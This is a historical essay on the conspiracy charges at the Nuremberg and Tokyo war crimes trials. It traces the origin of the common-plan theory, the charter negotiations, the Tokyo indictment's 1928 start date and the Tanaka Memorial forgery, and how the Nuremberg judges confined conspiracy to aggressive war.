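# The conspiracy charges at Nuremberg and Tokyo, and what historians found about how the wars were made

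## The two trials, the charge of conspiracy and the wars behind them

After the Second World War, the Allies tried the surviving leaders of Germany and Japan before two international courts, at Nuremberg from 1945 to 1946 and in Tokyo from 1946 to 1948. Both indictments opened with the charge that the accused had joined in a "common plan or conspiracy" to wage aggressive war. The charge, devised by American officials, was both an accusation against the defendants and a historical explanation that attributed a long series of invasions to an agreement among them. The Nuremberg judges accepted it in a much reduced form, while a majority of the Tokyo judges found that a single conspiracy had run from before 1928 to 1945. Historians have since questioned how much of either country's invasions a single plan can explain, and they disagree with the courts most over Japan.

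### The tribunals

The United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union created the Nuremberg court, formally the International Military Tribunal, by a treaty, the *London Agreement of 8 August 1945* (1945). Under the charter annexed to it, each power appointed one judge and one alternate, and a conviction needed three votes. The charter covered three kinds of crime. Crimes against peace meant planning, preparing, starting or waging an aggressive war or a war in breach of treaties, or joining a common plan to do so. War crimes were breaches of the laws of war, such as killing prisoners or plundering occupied towns. Crimes against humanity included the extermination, enslavement, deportation and persecution of civilians. The charter does not define "aggression" because the negotiators never agreed on a definition.

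The prosecutors lodged their indictment in Berlin on 18 October 1945 against 24 men and six organisations, among them the SS, the Gestapo, and the General Staff and High Command. According to the official record of the International Military Tribunal (1947), the trial opened on 20 November 1945 and ran to 403 open sessions; it ended on 1 October 1946. Twenty-two of the men received verdicts. Robert Ley, who ran the Nazi labour organisation, had killed himself in prison, and the industrialist Gustav Krupp was too ill to stand trial. The judges tried Martin Bormann, Hitler's private secretary, in his absence. Count Two charged crimes against peace, Count Three war crimes and Count Four crimes against humanity. Count One charged a common plan or conspiracy to commit all three kinds of crime.

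General Douglas MacArthur, who governed occupied Japan as Supreme Commander for the Allied Powers, set up the International Military Tribunal for the Far East (IMTFE) in Tokyo by proclamation on 19 January 1946. It first had places for nine judges, from the United States, Britain, China, the Soviet Union, France, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and later for two more, from India and the Philippines. The first chapter of its judgment, *Establishment and Proceedings of the Tribunal*, recounts the trial. The prosecutors lodged their indictment on 29 April 1946, and the court heard evidence from 3 June 1946 to 10 February 1948. Two of the 28 accused died during the trial, and the judges declared a third unfit to be tried. The judges convicted the other 25 in November 1948.

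The Tokyo prosecutors chose those 28 partly as representatives, so the defendants need not have worked together as a group. *What Are Class A War Criminals?*, a chapter on the political history of the trial, lists the four tests for selection: a man had to be chargeable with crimes against peace, represent an event or an organisation, face firm evidence, and have joined the conspiracy or at least not opposed it. Most of the team knew little about Japanese politics, so picking men who had held high posts at the time of each major incident was efficient. On 8 April 1946 they struck Ishiwara Kanji from the list of candidates, although he was one of the officers who had planned the seizure of Manchuria in 1931. They then added the diplomat Shigemitsu Mamoru and General Umezu Yoshijirō, both proposed by the Soviet prosecutor.

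Their indictment had 55 counts in three groups, which the prosecution explained in a note entitled *The Indictment*. Counts 1 to 36 dealt with crimes against peace, and the first five charged conspiracy. Count 1 covered the whole plan, from 1 January 1928 to 2 September 1945. Counts 2 to 5 covered its alleged phases separately: the conquest of Manchuria, the conquest of China as a whole, the wider war against the Western powers and the Soviet Union, and a pact with Germany and Italy to dominate the world. Counts 6 to 17 charged planning wars against named countries, Counts 18 to 26 starting them, and Counts 27 to 36 waging them. Counts 37 to 52 alleged murder, and Counts 53 to 55 alleged breaches of the laws of war.

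The two courts also worked from very different evidence. The Nuremberg case rested largely on captured German papers, some of which Allied troops had found in salt mines or behind false walls, and the defence disputed the authenticity of only one or two. In Tokyo the judges lacked the originals of many important army, navy, Foreign Office and cabinet records. They were told that bombing had burned some and that the armed services had destroyed others after the surrender. The judges instead gave weight to the diary of Kido Kōichi, a close adviser to the emperor and himself a defendant, and to the memoirs that Harada Kumao compiled as secretary to the elder statesman Prince Saionji. The lost files might have contained a plan, but without them the court had to infer one from events.

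### Conspiracy as a crime and as a rule of liability

In English and American law, a conspiracy is an agreement between two or more people to commit a crime, and it is a separate crime from the one they plan. If three people agree to rob a bank and the police arrest them before the robbery, a court can still convict all three of conspiracy, because the agreement itself is the offence. Some American jurisdictions also require an outward step, such as hiring a getaway car.

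Now suppose the robbery goes ahead and the gunman shoots a guard. Although the driver never entered the bank, a prosecutor can argue that he is responsible for the robbery, and perhaps for the shooting, because the others were carrying out a plan he had joined. Used this way, conspiracy is a mode of liability, a legal rule for holding a person responsible for a crime that others physically carried out. The driver's responsibility depends on how much the plan covered, so a prosecutor who alleges a very large plan can hold each member responsible for a great deal.

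The Nuremberg charter used conspiracy in both ways. Its definition of crimes against peace made it a crime to take part in a conspiracy for aggressive war. Under a closing paragraph, leaders, organisers, instigators and accomplices in a common plan to commit any of the charter's crimes were responsible for everything that anyone did in carrying it out. The charter expressly named conspiracy as a crime only in connection with aggressive war, but Count One of the indictment also alleged a conspiracy to commit war crimes and crimes against humanity. The Tokyo charter repeated the words about a common plan or conspiracy in its own definition of crimes against peace.

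Lawyers from continental Europe had trouble with conspiracy as a separate crime. Jackson (1949), who negotiated the charter for the United States and then led the American prosecution, wrote in *Report of Robert H. Jackson, United States Representative* that Continental law punished aiding and abetting but did not recognise every aspect of conspiracy. He added that Continental jurists did not always think well of the doctrine. French and Soviet law were both variants of the Continental system, and German law belongs to the same family.

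A French or German lawyer would approach the bank robbery differently, by asking what the driver had done. If the robbery took place, the lawyer would readily accept that he shared the guilt as an accomplice, but if it never took place, there was ordinarily no crime for him to be an accomplice to. Continental codes did punish some agreements alone, chiefly plots against the state and membership of criminal bands, and Soviet law had sweeping offences against counter-revolutionary groups. But these were particular offences, and a French prosecutor had no general crime of agreement that he could attach to whatever crime the accused had in mind.

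According to Jackson, the French and Soviet delegations nonetheless accepted the charge at London as suited to the offences in the charter. He wrote this after the judges had read the provision narrowly, and he complained that they had missed the framers' clear intention. He therefore had an interest in showing that the other delegations had fully agreed.

### The wars, 1928 to 1941

Adolf Hitler became chancellor of Germany on 30 January 1933. That October Germany left the League of Nations, and in March 1935 it restored conscription and announced a peacetime army of 500,000 men. On 7 March 1936 German troops reoccupied the Rhineland, which the Treaty of Versailles had demilitarised. On 5 November 1937 Hitler told a small group of ministers and commanders that Germany needed living space and discussed taking Austria and Czechoslovakia by force. The surviving account of that meeting, by Hitler's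 adjutant Friedrich Hossbach, became a central document at Nuremberg.

Germany's first target was Austria. On 9 March 1938 the Austrian chancellor, Kurt Schuschnigg, announced a plebiscite on independence; Hitler sent an ultimatum on 11 March and troops the next day. At Munich on 29 September Britain and France agreed that Germany could take the Sudetenland, the German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia, and on 15 March 1939 German forces occupied Bohemia and Moravia. Britain then promised to support Poland. Hitler had his forces prepare to attack Poland at any time from 1 September, concluded a non-aggression pact with the Soviet Union on 23 August, and invaded Poland on 1 September 1939. Britain and France declared war two days later. Germany attacked Denmark and Norway in April 1940, the Low Countries and France in May, Yugoslavia and Greece in April 1941, and the Soviet Union on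 22 June 1941. It declared war on the United States on 11 December.

For Japan the prosecutors began earlier, alleging a plot from 1 January 1928 to stage an incident in Manchuria as a pretext for conquest. They made this allegation in an appendix to their indictment, IMTFE's *Summarized Particulars showing the principal Matters and Events*. They attributed the plot to the Japanese army, above all the Kwantung Army, which was stationed in southern Manchuria and whose officers repeatedly acted without Tokyo's approval. The first major event they listed under this plot came more than three years later, in September 1931. Kwantung Army officers had killed the Manchurian warlord Zhang Zuolin by blowing up his train on 4 June 1928, but no occupation followed.

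On 18 September 1931 officers of the same army set off an explosion on a Japanese-owned railway near Mukden, blamed Chinese soldiers and began to occupy Manchuria. The puppet state of Manchukuo followed in March 1932, and a year later Japan gave notice that it would leave the League of Nations. In August 1936 senior ministers adopted a policy statement that set out aims for both the Asian mainland and the southern seas. A clash at the Marco Polo Bridge near Beijing on 7 July 1937 grew into full-scale war with China. Japanese troops also fought Soviet forces at Lake Khasan in 1938 and at Khalkhin-Gol, on the Mongolian border, in 1939.

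Japan turned south after Germany's victories in western Europe. In September 1940 it moved troops into northern French Indochina and signed the Tripartite Pact with Germany and Italy. When it occupied southern Indochina in July 1941, the United States froze Japanese assets and cut off oil. On 7 and 8 December 1941 Japanese forces attacked Pearl Harbor, Malaya, Hong Kong and the Philippines.

### Four claims about a plan

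Historians of Nazi Germany label explanations of such a sequence intentionalist or structuralist. An intentionalist explanation gives most weight to the leaders' long-held aims. For the invasion of the Soviet Union, it would start from what Hitler wrote in the 1920s about land in the East. A structuralist (or "functionalist") explanation gives most weight to institutions, rivalries and circumstances, such as the strain of rearmament on the economy or officials' competition for Hitler's favour. The labels describe an emphasis, and most accounts mix the two. A structuralist account does not make an invasion an accident or excuse the people who ordered it.

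The distinction also applies to Japan, where the judges themselves described a long struggle between the military and the civil servants who ran the ministries. Given such a struggle, saying "Japan decided" can hide who decided and over whose objections. There may still have been a plot, since one side in the struggle could have been conspiring.

Arguments about the two trials often run together four claims that need separate proof:

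1. The attacks were deliberate.
2. Someone planned each attack beforehand.
3. All the attacks came from one plan.
4. One group held that plan throughout.

For the conspiracy charges, a single plan means one design, held by one continuing group, that is said to explain the whole series of attacks. Showing that each attack was deliberate and carefully planned does not prove such a plan, because each could have been planned separately, and even a design for the whole series could have passed from one group to another. The main alternative is improvised aggression, meaning deliberate attacks chosen step by step as openings, pressures and rivalries arose.

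The directive of April 1939, the meeting on 23 May at which Hitler announced his decision, and his speech to his commanders on 22 August leave little doubt that he meant to attack Poland and prepared to do so. The evidence is more ambiguous about whether the attack followed a single plan. According to an unsigned record of the August speech, which the International Military Tribunal accepted as evidence, Hitler said he had first intended to turn against the West in a few years and only afterwards against the East, but had dropped that order because circumstances had changed. Historians who believe in a single plan can answer that the goal stayed fixed and only the sequence changed, while those who doubt it can reply that a plan doesn't explain much if it leaves open whom to fight first. Much of the dispute over Germany is about how specific an aim must be to count as a plan.

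It is easier to identify a continuous group in Germany, which had the same leader and ruling party from 1933 to 1945, than in Japan, where thirteen men served as prime minister between January 1928 and December 1941. The Japanese officers who staged the explosion near Mukden were not the men who sent the fleet to Hawaii. To prove Count 1, the Tokyo prosecutors had to show that an agreement had survived all those changes of government and that each defendant had joined it.

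## The prosecutors' case for one common plan

The theory that one conspiracy lay behind Germany's crimes took shape in Washington in the autumn of 1944, before the American government had decided to hold a trial. Henry Morgenthau, the secretary of the treasury, wanted to execute the principal Nazi leaders without a hearing and turn Germany into a country of small farmers. He argued that trials would create martyrs and give the Nazis a platform. According to Crimes of War, an educational project on the law of armed conflict, Roosevelt and Churchill initialled his plan at Quebec that September. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, thought the plan would wreck Europe's economy. He also believed that executions without trial would compromise the Allies and keep them from recording the full story of Nazi crimes, so he asked his staff for a judicial alternative.

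### The Bernays memorandum

Murray Bernays, a New York lawyer serving as a lieutenant colonel in the War Department, proposed the alternative in a memorandum of 15 September 1944. The law of war, as most governments understood it, protected enemy soldiers and the inhabitants of occupied territory once fighting had begun. It did not cover the persecution of Jews, trade unionists and political opponents inside Germany in the 1930s, because Germany was then at peace and most of the victims were its own citizens.

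British officials wanted to keep to that limit. In August 1944 their ambassador in Washington, Lord Halifax, proposed that international action deal only with war crimes in the traditional sense. According to *The Nuremberg Judgment Revisited* (1983), a legal study of Bernays's ideas, the British aimed to keep the genocide of the Jews out of the trial, on the ground that a state's treatment of its own nationals was its own affair. As late as April 1945 the British Lord Chancellor, Lord Simon, still assumed that most of the Jewish victims had been German, although most had come from Poland and the Soviet Union.

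The number of suspects was a separate difficulty. A draft handbook for the occupation listed five categories of Nazi officials for arrest, estimated to total more than 220,000 people. Prosecutors could not hope to find witnesses to what each had personally done.

Bernays proposed prosecuting the regime itself. A 1982 *New York Review of Books* review of Bradley F. Smith's history *The Road to Nuremberg* outlines the plan. An international court would try the Nazi government and its party and state agencies for "conspiracy to commit murder, terrorism, and the destruction of peaceful populations". If it upheld the charge, it would sentence the principal leaders. Other Allied courts would then convict Germans on proof that they had belonged to one of the guilty organisations.

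For example, if storm troopers beat up a Jewish shopkeeper in Berlin in 1935, the beating on its own was a matter for German law. But if the Nazis had already agreed to wage a criminal war, and if terrorising Jews at home was part of preparing for it, a prosecutor could present the beating as a step in an international crime, even though it happened before the war and the victim was German. A later court could try the storm troopers as members of a criminal organisation, and prosecutors would not have to prove which of them had struck the blows.

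Smith thought the scheme was legally flawed because it presumed guilt from mere membership and relied on a concept largely alien to European law. The scheme also required the court to find that the plan already existed in 1935 and included the persecution of German Jews. Without that finding, the court could not punish the beating. The more early crimes the prosecutors wanted to include, the earlier and broader they had to make the plan.

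Smith nonetheless called the memorandum the most important source of the ideas behind the Nuremberg prosecutions. He also thought Bernays had a limited view of what had happened during the war. In 1949 Bernays still claimed that most of the atrocities against Jews had taken place before the war began. Someone who believed that would naturally have put great weight on a theory that also covered peacetime acts.

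### From Malmédy to the "master plan"

No department had approved Bernays's plan by the end of 1944. During that year's election campaign, Republicans claimed that Morgenthau's proposals were stiffening German resistance, and Roosevelt publicly distanced himself from the proposals. The War Department then had less need of an alternative. Senior officers in the army's legal branch also opposed Bernays's plan. They saw no legal basis for convicting anyone of starting the war, and they denied that conspiracy was a crime in international law.

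The plan regained support after SS troops killed some seventy American prisoners near Malmédy, in Belgium, during the Battle of the Bulge. When the news became public, one supporter of a trial complained that, on the army lawyers' view, it might be impossible to convict any member of the SS regiment involved. Stimson, Secretary of State Edward Stettinius and Attorney General Francis Biddle soon concluded that the killings were part of a "purposeful and systematic conspiracy" to dominate other nations by breaking the rules of war. On 22 January 1945 they sent Roosevelt a joint memorandum recommending an international trial for the "prime" Nazi leaders and other courts for lesser offenders (summarised in Heller, 2011, *The Nuremberg Military Tribunals and the origins of International Criminal Law*).

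Smith criticised how quickly these officials moved from one massacre to a definite plan. They reached their conclusion within weeks, before Allied troops had captured most of the German state papers on which the later case rested. Prosecutors often begin with a theory and look for proof afterwards, but in this case the crimes they could prosecute also depended on the theory, so they could not easily give it up.

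Roosevelt accepted the recommendation without comment. At Yalta in February 1945, the Allied leaders decided nothing important about war criminals, but American officials went ahead as though the policy were settled. Bernays revised his scheme with Samuel Rosenman, an adviser to Roosevelt, and Herbert Wechsler of the Justice Department. On 2 May, President Truman appointed Robert Jackson, a Supreme Court justice, to lead the prosecution.

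Five weeks later Jackson (1945) set out the case in public in *Justice Jackson's Report to the President on Atrocities and War Crimes*. He told Truman that the American prosecution was concerned with "the Nazi master plan" and would leave aside barbarities that had occurred independently of it. In his account, each step of the plan made the next one possible. The Nazis first destroyed the trade unions, the opposition and the rule of law, which left nobody inside Germany able to resist them. They then used agents and bribery to weaken neighbouring countries, and made promises about the Rhineland, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Russia to keep their victims unprepared. Finally they attacked and plundered the countries they had deceived.

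This argument is serious and does not depend on finding a master document. One broken promise might reflect a change of mind, but Germany repeatedly made promises when it gained from calm and broke them when it was ready to act, which suggests a settled practice of deception by people who knew what they were aiming for. The argument also explains why terror at home and conquest abroad grew together under the same leaders.

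Jackson overstated the case in places. He wrote that the Nazis had not hesitated to instigate Japan's attack on the United States. Berlin had encouraged Japan to enter the war, but the Japanese did not tell the Germans about the attack on Pearl Harbor beforehand. Jackson also told Truman that under all legal systems, everyone who joined in forming or carrying out a criminal plan was liable for each crime committed under it. Within three weeks he was negotiating in London with lawyers whose legal systems did not have the rule in that form.

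### The negotiations in London

The four delegations met from 26 June to 8 August 1945. Judge Robert Falco and Professor André Gros represented France, and General Iona Nikitchenko and Professor Aron Trainin represented the Soviet Union. Sir David Maxwell Fyfe led the British for most of the conference.

The American conspiracy charge depended on treating aggressive war as a crime, and Gros objected to this. He argued that governments at the League of Nations had often called aggressive war an international crime but had attached to it only a duty to repair the damage. He did not want critics to complain later that the Allies had punished "something that was not actually criminal". He also reminded Jackson that two prominent American lawyers, Robert Lansing and James Brown Scott, had denied any such criminal liability after the First World War. Jackson could only reply that American opinion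 had changed greatly since then. If Gros was right, an agreement to launch a war was not an agreement to commit a crime, and a charge of conspiracy in the ordinary sense would fail.

Maxwell Fyfe hinted at a way round the problem. English courts had sometimes convicted people of conspiring to do things that were wrongful but would not have been criminal if one person had done them alone. A court might therefore treat a war in breach of a treaty as unlawful, and an agreement to start one as a crime. Maxwell Fyfe did not pursue the idea. In *Nuremberg and the Crime Against Peace*, a 2007 study of the conference minutes, Clark reads the remark as a suggestion and thinks Jackson failed to notice it.

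The Soviet delegates had less difficulty with punishing individuals. They believed Allied leaders had already established that the Nazi leaders were criminals, so the court only had to decide how guilty each man was and sentence him. Their draft covered anyone who had "directed or participated in" preparing or carrying out the listed crimes, and held that person responsible for every violation Axis forces committed in the process. A minister who helped prepare the invasion of Poland could therefore have been held responsible for massacres there. This gave the Americans much of the shared liability they wanted without making an agreement a crime in itself.

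Jackson also wanted to punish the agreement itself. One of his drafts made it a crime to enter into a common plan to subjugate other nations if the plan involved criminal acts or was reasonably likely to, even if those acts were combined with lawful ones. Maxwell Fyfe asked him whether he meant to make entering into the plan "a substantive crime". Jackson agreed, and added that knowing incitement and planning were as criminal as carrying out the plan.

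For most of the conference, however, Jackson seemed to treat conspiracy as a mode of liability. Clark says he cannot tell which doctrine Jackson was defending. He suggests that Jackson may have wanted to add a separate penalty for the agreement, or to catch people who joined the plan but withdrew before the fighting began. This ambiguity allowed the delegates to accept the word "conspiracy" without settling what it meant.

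The French and Soviet delegations eventually agreed to include conspiracy. The minutes don't show why they agreed, since Jackson noted that much of the bargaining took place in private conversations. The wording they approved was narrower than Bernays's design and made conspiracy a separate crime only for aggressive war. The charter covered persecution inside Germany only if it was connected to another of the listed crimes, so prosecutors who wanted to include the 1930s still had to connect those years to the war.

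### Count One

The indictment of October 1945 went beyond that wording. Count One, which the French history website PHDN reproduces, accused all the defendants of joining a common plan "to commit, or which involved the commission of," all three kinds of crime. It held each of them responsible for everything anyone had done in carrying out the plan. Under the heading, the drafters nevertheless cited Article 6 of the charter, "especially 6 (a)", the paragraph on crimes against peace.

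The prosecutors gave the plan no starting date, writing only of "a period of years preceding 8 May 1945". Their detailed allegations began with the Nazi Party, which they treated as the core of the conspiracy and said was founded in 1920. The judges later dated the party's formation to 1919 and described the charge as covering the twenty-five years from then to the end of the war. Both dates have a basis, since a small German Workers' Party was founded in January 1919 and took its better-known name the following year.

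The drafters also allowed the plan to grow. They described a plan for aggressive war that "came to embrace" war crimes, and conceded elsewhere in the count that the conspirators' aims had expanded as their power increased. This concession made the case harder to refute. A defendant could not defend himself by showing that nobody in 1933 had planned to invade Norway, because the conspirators did not need to have chosen every target in advance. But a plan that can take in each new target still needs a constant aim, or it becomes a name for whatever its members did next. For the prosecutors, that aim was to overturn the Versailles settlement and take land in Europe by force if necessary.

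The four prosecution teams divided the counts among themselves, and the Americans took Count One. When the reading of that count ended on 20 November, the speaker called it "America's responsibility", according to PHDN's transcript, and a British prosecutor began on Count Two. Jackson opened the American case the next morning. He acknowledged that the crimes against humanity fell into two groups, those inside Germany before and during the war and those in occupied territory, but he denied that the Nazis had separated them in their planning. In PHDN's transcript, he called the struggle in Germany "but a practice skirmish" for a worldwide campaign. Jackson was presenting Bernays's link between peacetime persecution and war to the judges as historical fact.

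At the end of the trial, Jackson praised the count for its simplicity. In *Closing Arguments for Conviction of Nazi War Criminals*, he told the court that it required only three inquiries: whether anyone had committed the crimes in the charter, whether they had done so under a common plan, and whether these defendants were among those responsible. The prosecution's argument depended mostly on the second. Few people in the courtroom could doubt that the crimes had taken place, and a man who had never seen a massacre could still be held responsible for one if he had knowingly joined the plan that produced it.

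The captured documents gave this case a solid foundation. According to Jackson's later account, the records of Hitler's conferences with his commanders showed so clearly that the attacks from Poland onwards were aggressive that almost nobody at the trial denied it. The prosecutors had to rely more on inference to connect the attacks with each other, with the camps of 1933 and with every defendant. The judges accepted much less of that inference than Jackson had asked them to.

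### The same charge in Tokyo

Archives West's catalogue, *Murray C. Bernays papers, 1919-1975*, records that Bernays had intended to go to Japan for the trial, where the authorities were also to use his plan, but that illness led him to retire. Joseph Keenan, a former head of the criminal division of the US Justice Department, became chief prosecutor in Tokyo. Arthur Comyns Carr, the British member of the prosecution team, drafted much of the indictment. By the spring of 1946 he and his colleagues could work from the Nuremberg indictment and watch that trial in progress.

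Count 1 followed the Nuremberg wording closely. It accused all the defendants of taking part, as leaders, organisers, instigators or accomplices, in forming or executing a common plan or conspiracy, and held them responsible for all acts done in carrying it out. The alleged aim was Japanese military, naval, political and economic domination of East Asia, the Pacific and Indian Oceans, and the countries and islands in and around them. To achieve this, the conspirators had allegedly agreed that Japan should wage aggressive or unlawful war against any country that might oppose it.

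Because of that last phrase, the prosecutors needed to show only an agreement to dominate the region and fight whoever resisted, not that anyone in 1928 had intended to bomb Hawaii. On that reading, the United States became a target when it stood in the way. The phrase also allowed for changes of direction, including Japan's long argument over whether to fight the Soviet Union in the north or move south against the European colonies.

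The Tokyo count was narrower than Nuremberg's in that it dealt only with crimes against peace. The drafters put alleged conspiracies to murder prisoners and to permit breaches of the laws of war into separate counts. But the Tokyo count covered a much larger geographic area, and Japan had no counterpart to the Nazi Party. To prove that a conspiring group existed, the prosecutors therefore had to rely largely on the same events that they attributed to its plan.

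The prosecutors could still make a substantial case. The Kwantung Army blew up Zhang Zuolin's train in 1928 and staged another railway explosion in 1931, and the later operation gave Japan a base on the mainland. Control of Manchuria brought Japanese forces to the edge of northern China. The war in China then increased Japan's need for oil, rubber and metals, many of which were in the European colonies to the south. Governments that had not ordered a conquest usually kept it, paid for it and defended it abroad. Looking back from 1941, an observer could see more than a decade in which officers acted first and ministers accepted the results, always toward a larger empire.

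The prosecutors also had an answer to the rapid turnover of governments. In English or American law, a conspiracy does not end just because its members change. A driver who joins a gang of bank robbers in its eighth year has joined the conspiracy, even if he has never met the founders. On this view, a man who entered the cabinet in 1940 could have joined a plan that others had made in 1928.

But to be part of a conspiracy, a person must join the same agreement as the others. A minister who took office after the seizure of Manchuria and decided to keep it may have been continuing a plan, or he may have been making a new decision about a situation that other people had created. The prosecutors included Counts 2 to 5 in case the judges saw only smaller agreements. If Count 1 failed, the court could still have found one plot to seize Manchuria and another to fight the Western powers.

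### Why the plot began on 1 January 1928

Nothing notable happened on that day, and the prosecutors did not identify a meeting or document that started the conspiracy. They seem to have chosen a round date either to include an event later that year or to fall shortly after an earlier one.

The killing of Zhang Zuolin in June 1928 is the most obvious candidate, since it resembled the Mukden explosion in its method and in the officers' attempt to blame Chinese. Starting the period in January left room for any preparation the killing had required. The killing is less convincing as the start of a national plan, because Tanaka Giichi, then prime minister, had hoped to protect Japan's interests in Manchuria by working with Zhang. The officers who killed him were wrecking their own government's policy.

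The 1928 starting date may also have a legal explanation. In August of that year Japan, Germany, the United States and other countries signed the Kellogg-Briand Pact, renouncing war as an instrument of national policy. Jackson had made the pact the centre of his argument that aggressive war was already a crime, and a plot that began in the same year would fit that argument. But the argument did not require the plot to begin in 1928. Someone who joined a plot in 1925 and launched a war in 1931 would still have broken the pact, and the Nuremberg drafters had dated their conspiracy from the founding of the Nazi Party, years before the pact was signed.

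The most notorious explanation involves the Tanaka Memorial, supposedly a secret report from Tanaka to the emperor in July 1927. According to its best-known lines, Japan had to take Manchuria and Mongolia in order to conquer China, and China in order to conquer the world. A Chinese version appeared in 1929, and English translations spread after Japan's seizure of Manchuria made the text seem prophetic. During the war, Frank Capra's *Why We Fight* films, which the US government made to train its soldiers, presented it to American audiences as Japan's blueprint.

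Historians now generally regard the Tanaka Memorial as a forgery. Nobody has found a Japanese original, and the text contains mistakes that Tanaka would hardly have made. It describes the elder statesman Yamagata Aritomo taking part in discussions about the Nine-Power Treaty on China after it was signed in February 1922, but he had died a few days before the signing. Tanaka did hold a conference on China policy in Tokyo in the summer of 1927, which gave the forger a plausible setting, but its participants did not adopt a programme of world conquest.

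The prosecutors in Tokyo did not put the memorial in evidence as a genuine state paper, and the judges did not cite it in their judgment. It came up in the cross-examination of Qin Dechun, a Chinese general who appeared for the prosecution. He conceded that he could not prove it authentic, but said that Japan's later conduct made its author look like a remarkable prophet. But a forger in the late 1920s who knew of Japan's ambitions in Manchuria could have guessed the next step correctly, and a correct guess does not show that Japan's leaders had agreed on the steps after it.

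The memorial may still have influenced the people who framed the charge. Many officials and journalists had by then taken it as fact for years, and Counts 2 to 4 treat Manchuria, China and the wider war in much the same order as the memorial's plan of conquest. The similar order is poor evidence of borrowing, though, because any chronological indictment of Japan's wars would have followed it. A drafter who relied on the memorial would also have had good reason to begin the conspiracy in July 1927, when Tanaka supposedly submitted it, but Count 1 begins more than five months later.

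## What the Nuremberg judges accepted and refused

On 2 September 1946, two days after the last hearing, the Nuremberg judges withdrew with two interpreters for almost a month. According to *The Nuremberg Judges*, an account by the American public broadcaster PBS, they agreed on the first day to convict 16 of the defendants. The conspiracy count and the accused organisations were harder to decide.

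Sir Geoffrey Lawrence of Britain presided, and the other voting judges were Francis Biddle of the United States, Henri Donnedieu de Vabres of France and Iona Nikitchenko of the Soviet Union. Their alternates, who joined the discussion but had no vote, were Norman Birkett, John Parker, Robert Falco and Alexander Volchkov. Three of these men had dealt with the charge before the trial. Nikitchenko and Falco had negotiated the charter in London, and Biddle, as attorney general, had helped recommend a trial to Roosevelt.

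### The argument in private

Donnedieu de Vabres moved to strike out the conspiracy count altogether. He argued that international law did not recognise the offence and that the evidence did not prove it. He won over Biddle, who asked how anyone could speak of a conspiracy when "only one voice was heard, namely Hitler's". Historians know a good deal about such exchanges from Biddle's notes and minutes, which Syracuse University Libraries now hold.

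Birkett and Parker were convinced there had been a conspiracy and feared the whole case would collapse without it. Birkett told his colleagues that denying the war was planned would acquit the party, and asked them, "Do you want to acquit the Nazi regime?" Lawrence and the two Soviet judges sided with him. But Birkett was conflating planning with conspiracy. Count Two charged the planning of aggressive war separately, so the judges could find that German leaders had planned the war and still doubt that they had all joined one conspiracy.

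The four voting judges were now split two to two. The charter gave Lawrence the deciding vote in a tie on ordinary questions, so he could have defeated the motion to strike the count. But a conviction needed three votes. Unless Biddle or Donnedieu de Vabres changed his mind, the count would have stayed in the case and no one would have been convicted on it.

Biddle found a compromise, which was to apply the conspiracy charge to aggressive war and drop it for war crimes and crimes against humanity. This weakened the case against the Gestapo and the SD, the SS intelligence service, because both, according to PBS, operated independently of the war machinery. The French judges would not accept a result that seemed to exonerate the two organizations. In the end the court declared the Gestapo, the SD, the SS and the party's leadership corps criminal, but ruled that membership alone did not prove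 a person's guilt. Bernays had wanted later courts to convict Germans on little more than proof of membership, so the ruling made his scheme much less useful.

### What counted as a conspiracy

*The Charter and Judgment of the Nürnberg Tribunal* (1949), a United Nations memorandum for the organisation's legal experts, sets out the defence lawyers' objections to the conspiracy charge. They said that German law had no concept of conspiracy and that it was unfair to try Germans under it. They also argued that conspiring to start an illegal war had not been an international crime before 1939, so a conviction would break the rule against punishing people for acts that were not crimes at the time.

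The judges accepted the conspiracy charge only for aggressive war, the one crime for which the charter expressly named conspiracy. For the rest of Count One, the prosecutors had relied on the paragraph about shared responsibility at the end of Article 6, the charter's list of crimes. The judges read that paragraph as assigning liability for the listed crimes without adding a new one, and they disregarded the rest of the count. A later American tribunal at Nuremberg also struck out a charge that treated conspiracy to commit war crimes and crimes against humanity as a separate offence, according to a text in the Mazal Library, a collection of Holocaust documents.

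The judges also rejected most of the link the prosecutors had drawn between peacetime persecution and the war. They had no doubt that the Nazis had ruthlessly persecuted Jews and political opponents in Germany before 1939. But they did not think the evidence satisfactorily connected those acts with aggressive war, so they declined to make a general declaration that the acts were crimes against humanity under the charter. The judgment therefore did not cover an attack on a Jewish shopkeeper in Berlin in 1935, the kind of crime Bernays had designed his theory to include.

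The charter did not define a conspiracy to wage aggressive war, so the judges then had to. They rejected what they took to be the prosecutors' argument, that any significant part in the affairs of the Nazi Party or government was evidence of joining a criminal conspiracy. They held that a conspiracy had to be "clearly outlined in its criminal purpose" and not too far removed "from the time of decision and of action". The court therefore had to determine whether there was a concrete plan to wage war and who had taken part in it.

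Neither the party's 25-point programme of 1920 nor the political statements in Hitler's *Mein Kampf* met this standard. On the judges' approach, a criminal plan began only when people started to settle together on a particular crime, however long one of them had declared his aims. By refusing to count the early Nazi texts as a plan, the judges removed most of the 25 years that Count One covered. They found plans for war as early as 5 November 1937, the date of the meeting that Hossbach recorded, "and probably before that".

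### "Many separate plans"

The judges made three statements about the single conspiracy that are not fully consistent. They first wrote that they did not need to decide whether the evidence proved a master conspiracy among the defendants. A few sentences later they said the evidence made them certain that there had been "many separate plans rather than a single conspiracy". They then said it did not matter whether the prosecutors had conclusively proved a single conspiracy as broad and long as they alleged.

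The middle statement can be read as a finding against the single plot, or as a remark on a question the judges had just declined to settle. Either way, no conviction depended on a plot that began in 1919. Historians later doubted that one plan explained everything from the founding of the party to the end of the war, but the Nuremberg judges had not found that it did.

The invasion of Norway shows what the judges meant by separate plans. In the official record of the International Military Tribunal, they traced the idea to the defendants Erich Raeder, the admiral who headed the navy, and Alfred Rosenberg, who ran the Nazi Party's foreign affairs office. On 3 October 1939, a month into the war, Raeder's staff asked whether Germany could gain bases in Norway by force. On 16 December, Hitler still said he would prefer Norway to stay neutral. He issued the directive for an invasion on 1 March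 1940, and on 13 March General Alfred Jodl, the chief of operations at the armed forces high command, noted in his diary that Hitler was still looking for an excuse.

German troops landed in Norway on 9 April 1940. The defence argued that Germany had acted to forestall a British landing, and captured papers showed that the Allies had also planned one. The judges replied that the German plans were older and that Raeder's memorandum was about improving Germany's strategic position. They held that the invasion was an aggressive war, even though subordinates had suggested it and Hitler had been persuaded within a few months.

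Raeder's conduct over the Soviet Union also fits separate plans better than a single one. He tried to dissuade Hitler from invading and urged a campaign in the Mediterranean instead, partly because he wanted to defeat Britain first. Conspirators can disagree about timing and still share an aim, but the prosecutors would have found it awkward to show that Raeder had agreed to every war in the series when he had argued against the largest.

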